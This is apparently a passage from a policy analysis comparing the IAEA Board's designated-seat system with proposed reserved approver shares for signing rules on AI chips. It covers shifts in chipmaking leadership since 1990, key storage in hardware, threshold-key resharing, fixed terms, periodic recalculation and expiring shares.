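The review took four years and eight months from the conference's request to the amendment's entry into force, and it set no date for another review.

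### How China got a seat

China took its designated seat in 1984. The amendment that raised the number of "most advanced" members from nine to ten entered into force six years later.

The existing rule may already have allowed the Board to add China without anyone losing a place. If the Board counted China instead of India among the nine most advanced members, India would still qualify as the most advanced member in the Middle East and South Asia, and the number of designated seats would rise from 12 to 13. The amendment would then let the Board count both countries among the ten most advanced members.

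The quick agreement on China drew comparisons with the Board's seven-year argument over elected seats. Canada asked whether it was proper to reopen the issue of elected seats so soon after adding a designated one. Pakistan warned that refusing a modest increase in seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia would lead to demands for a much bigger one.

Western Europe was a harder case than China, since several countries there had developed nuclear industries after the list was drawn up. Spain said in 1987 that such states wanted a greater role, and that it "may even be dangerous to ignore that wish". In 1986 Italy had proposed raising the number of designated seats to 17, with seven for Western Europe. The plan failed, and the area still has four, although the shared seat gives more of its members a turn.

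### The reforms of 1997 and 1999

The 1997 package would have fixed the number of designated seats for each area and expanded the Board to 41 members. According to the IAEA text, it would also have let elected members stand for re-election immediately. After the package failed, Japan proposed a new amendment, which the General Conference adopted in 1999 with a change from Slovenia. This amendment also fixed the number of designated seats for each area, and it added one more, for Africa.

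| Area | Designated seats, 2025–26 | 1997 package | 1999 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Africa | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Far East | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total designated | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| Elected | 22 | 24 | 25 |
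| Board | 35 | 41 | 43 |

Neither reform would have taken a designated seat from any area. The added seats would have made it easier to include newcomers such as South Korea, and would have let Argentina and Brazil both hold designated seats. But the 1999 amendment would also fix the number of designated seats for each area, so the Board could no longer adjust the distribution as nuclear technology spread or declined. Western Europe would keep its four seats even if every country there closed its reactors, whereas the present rule would in principle let the Board move one of them to the Far East if the balance of nuclear technology shifted.

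The amendment still lacks the list of areas it requires, and too few governments have accepted it. Mayhew counts 60 acceptances by 2017, 64 by 2023 and 68 by July 2025, the latest figure in his September 2026 history.

The amendment needs acceptances from two-thirds of the membership, so the number required has risen as new members have joined, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. That is about 1.3 more a year, while acceptances rose by only one a year between 2017 and 2025. At those rates, the amendment would never take effect. Even at two acceptances a year, the pace of 2023–25, closing the gap of 52 would take almost eighty years, because the number required would keep rising.

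A government that does not act on the amendment delays it as much as one that refuses it. Most of the twelve states not assigned to an area have not accepted it, although it would require the Agency to place them in one. The ILO's amendment to abolish its own reserved seats has been pending even longer, since 1986.

The amendment is also becoming outdated. If it entered into force, the Board would adopt a distribution of seats that members negotiated more than 25 years earlier. Some members argue that the amendment no longer reflects the Agency's membership, which has grown considerably since 1999. Others reply that reopening it would mean renegotiating a bargain that took most of a decade to reach.

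### Which states would have led in chips since 1990

Leadership in chipmaking has moved between countries faster than the IAEA's list has changed. One way to test a reserved list is to apply the same rule at several dates, giving one share to the leading state in each production step.

The steps need adjustment for earlier dates, because today's AI processors did not exist in 1990. The table below uses advanced processors for design, the most advanced manufacturing processes for fabrication, and ordinary working memory (DRAM) for the dates before high-bandwidth memory appeared. It assigns each company to the state where it has its headquarters. The entries are based on the broad history of the industry, not on a single set of statistics.

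| Step | About 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | United States | United States | United States |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Japan | United States | United States | Taiwan |
| Lithography | Japan | Japan | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| Memory | Japan | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea |

In 1990 Japanese companies sold about half of the world's semiconductors, and Nikon and Canon led in lithography. South Korean companies, above all Samsung, overtook their Japanese rivals in memory during the 1990s. ASML passed Nikon in the early 2000s. Intel had the most advanced manufacturing process for logic chips until about 2018, when TSMC overtook it.

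The leader changed at least once in three of the four steps, and twice in fabrication. The list would have had two states in 1990 (Japan and the United States), three in both 2000 and 2010, and four in 2026. Japan would have led three steps in 1990 and none in 2010. Only the United States would have been on both the 1990 and 2026 lists.

Fabrication in 1990 is the most debatable entry. Japan was strongest in memory, and a comparison limited to processors would put the United States first because of Intel. The number of changes would then fall from four to three, but the states on the list would be the same at every date.

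A longer list would have been more stable. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States all had important companies in at least one of these steps throughout the period, so a list of five or six countries would probably have included them each time. Taiwan is the main exception. In 1990 TSMC was only three years old and well behind the leaders, so treaty negotiators would have had little reason to reserve a share for Taiwan.

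Four changes in 36 years is an average of one every nine years. Ansari cites estimates that imply that on-chip metering would take 5.5 to 8 years to go from the start of development to wide use. If changes in leadership came at random at the past rate, the chance of at least one would be about 46% over 5.5 years and 59% over 8 years. Four changes are too few to give a precise rate, but there is a serious chance that a list of leading states made at the start of development would be wrong by the time the chips were in use.

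If producers had followed the IAEA's practice of adding newcomers without removing anyone, the list would have grown from two states to five by 2026. Japan would still have a share, with some justification, since it ranks second in lithography and leads in photoresist. But if every approver had a veto over new rules, a state that had lost its importance would have the same power as Taiwan to block them.

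### Old keys in old chips

When the IAEA's Board replaces a designated member, the old member loses its vote as soon as the new Board meets. Replacing the holder of a chip key could take years, because in Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme the manufacturer installs the approvers' public keys during assembly.

Ansari describes another design, which scatters as many as 10,000 small security blocks across the AI chip itself. Each block stores its public keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes when it prints the circuits. Nobody can alter those keys afterwards, and putting different keys in new chips requires a new mask.

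Suppose that Japan replaced the Netherlands on a list of approvers in 2035, and that new rules needed every approver's signature. Rules for chips made before 2035 would still need the Netherlands' signature, and rules for newer chips would need Japan's. Rules for all the world's chips would need both. The Netherlands would keep its veto over rules for the older chips until their owners retired them, and Japan would have no say over those rules.

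How long this took would depend on how quickly production grew. If output were constant and each chip stayed in use for six years, half the chips in use would still have the old list three years after the change. If factories doubled the computing power they produced every year, the older chips would provide only an eighth of the world's AI computing power by then, but that could still be enough for a very large training run.

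A government that expected the new approvers to impose stricter rules could buy up chips from the older generation, which would still be under the old list. The approvers would then have an interest in making the two sets of rules identical, which would give the departing state more bargaining power.

Storing the list in firmware would avoid this split, because an ordinary update could change the keys in every chip. But if updates needed every approver's signature, the Netherlands would have to sign its own removal, and a lower threshold would again let a majority delete other states' keys.

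A joint key offers a better way to change holders. Each state's fragment is a point on a curve *f*(*x*) whose value at zero is the private key *s*. To replace a state, the others jointly create a random curve *g*(*x*) with *g*(0) = 0, and each adds its value of *g* to its old fragment. The new fragments lie on *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*), which still equals *s* at zero, so the public key in the chips stays the same. The departing state's old fragment does not lie on the new curve. The remaining states can jointly compute a new point for the incoming state without revealing *s*.

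The procedure has two weaknesses. The old fragments still work together, so if three signatures are enough, the departing state could sign with any two states that had secretly kept theirs. The procedure also needs enough current holders to take part. If the joint key required all of them to sign, the departing state could block the procedure by refusing, just as it could refuse to sign an update removing its separate key.

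### Fixed terms

The IAEA's designated seats have one-year terms, but the states holding them changed little because the Board could always name the same ones again. Fixed terms for reserved shares seem the simplest way to keep the list current, but they could fail in the same way if holders can be reappointed.

To force turnover, an agreement would have to forbid immediate renewal, as the IAEA does for elected members and once did for the producers of source material. That would suit seats that many states could fill equally well. But a reserved share is supposed to go to a state whose cooperation the others need, and they would still need it after the term ended. If a chip agreement had started in 1990 with ten-year terms and no immediate renewal, the United States would have been ineligible in the 2000s, while it led both design and fabrication.

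States could also get around the ban. Argentina and Brazil have stayed on the Board by moving between reserved and elected seats, and a chip producer could do the same if the agreement had both reserved and elected shares.

### Automatic reviews

A scheduled review might only require the parties to discuss the list. The IAEA's experience suggests this would achieve little, since eleven years of consultations on elected seats after 1977 produced no amendment.

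A stronger version would recalculate the list by an agreed method and apply the result without another vote. Every few years, an independent body could identify the leading state in each production step. The negotiators would have to agree on the steps and measures at the start, which IAEA members never managed to do, but this might be easier before they knew which states a later review would favour.

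The interval between reviews would need to match the pace of change. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold in the European Union's AI Act from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and review it periodically. Training computation has recently grown tenfold about every 20 months, so a review every five years would leave the threshold out of date most of the time. Chip leadership has changed much more slowly, so a review of the reserved list every four or five years would probably be often enough.

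When two states are closely ranked, frequent reviews could move a share back and forth between them, and each change would leave another generation of chips with a different list. The agreement could require a challenger to come first in two successive reviews before it took over a share. This would prevent most temporary changes, but would also keep some declining producers on the list longer.

The next table applies these rules to a list that starts in 1990. It assumes reviews or new terms every ten years and treats every share as belonging to the leader of a production step.

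| Rule | Japan loses its last share | Taiwan gains a share |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA practice | Not by 2026 | When the holders agree to add it |
| Ten-year terms, no immediate renewal | 2000 | 2020 |
| Recalculation every ten years | 2010 | 2020 |
| Recalculation, with a lead in two successive reviews | 2020 | 2030 |

Recalculating every ten years gives the most sensible result here. Japan would have lost its share in the first review after ASML overtook Nikon, and Taiwan would have gained one about two years after TSMC overtook Intel. This is partly luck, because a change just after a review would not have counted for almost ten years. With reviews every four years and a requirement to lead in two reviews in a row, Taiwan would have received its share in 2022 or 2026, depending on whether TSMC was already ahead in the 2018 review.

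### A list that lapses

A third approach is to let every reserved share end on a set date unless the participants renew it, much as rulesets expire in Aarne and Petrie's scheme. At the IAEA, states that want to change the formula have to collect acceptances, while the states it favours don't have to do anything. If reserved shares expired, the states that held them would have to win support for keeping them.

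The effect would depend on who voted on renewal. In a sense, the IAEA's list already lapses every year, but the designated members help to renew it. If five shares were reserved, four were elected and renewal took five votes, the producers could likewise renew their own shares forever. A vote of all the participating states would be a much stronger check, although it could also remove a producer for political reasons, as happened to South Africa in 1977.

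Routine renewals can also fail. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) reported that, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026 had been unable to adopt any of its five traditional resolutions. If the approvers had needed a vote like that to stay in place, its failure could have left no one authorised to update the world's AI chips.

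An agreement would therefore have to specify what happens after a lapse. If the reserved shares passed to elected states, those states would have a reason to vote against renewal. If the old holders stayed on until the participants chose new ones, the old holders would have a reason to delay the choice, and the expiry date would have little effect. A third option is to cancel the reserved shares and leave the remaining approvers to govern alone. If the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states were permanent approvers, they could still sign the chips' rules, but the producers would lose their protection.

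The hardware could carry out such a lapse without anyone's consent, using the same clock a guarantee processor uses to check whether its rules have expired. A manufacturer could store an expiry date beside each producer's public key, and after that date the chip would no longer require that state's signature. Older and newer chips would then drop the Netherlands on the same day, without the Dutch government having to sign for the removal.

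The other approvers could take advantage of a known expiry date. If the United States and China wanted a rule that hurt ASML, they could wait until the Dutch key expired before signing it. Staggering the dates would keep the producers from all losing their protection at once, but it would not help the producer whose date came first.

A scheduled recalculation could protect a producer that still led its step, because the agreement would oblige the permanent approvers to renew its key. But a chip cannot check market shares or factories, so it would still need a signed message specifying which state's key to accept next. If the permanent approvers sent that message, they could refuse to renew a state that had qualified. The independent reviewing body could send it instead, which would stop the approvers from blocking the renewal, but that body would then decide who held a veto over the world's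 AI chips.
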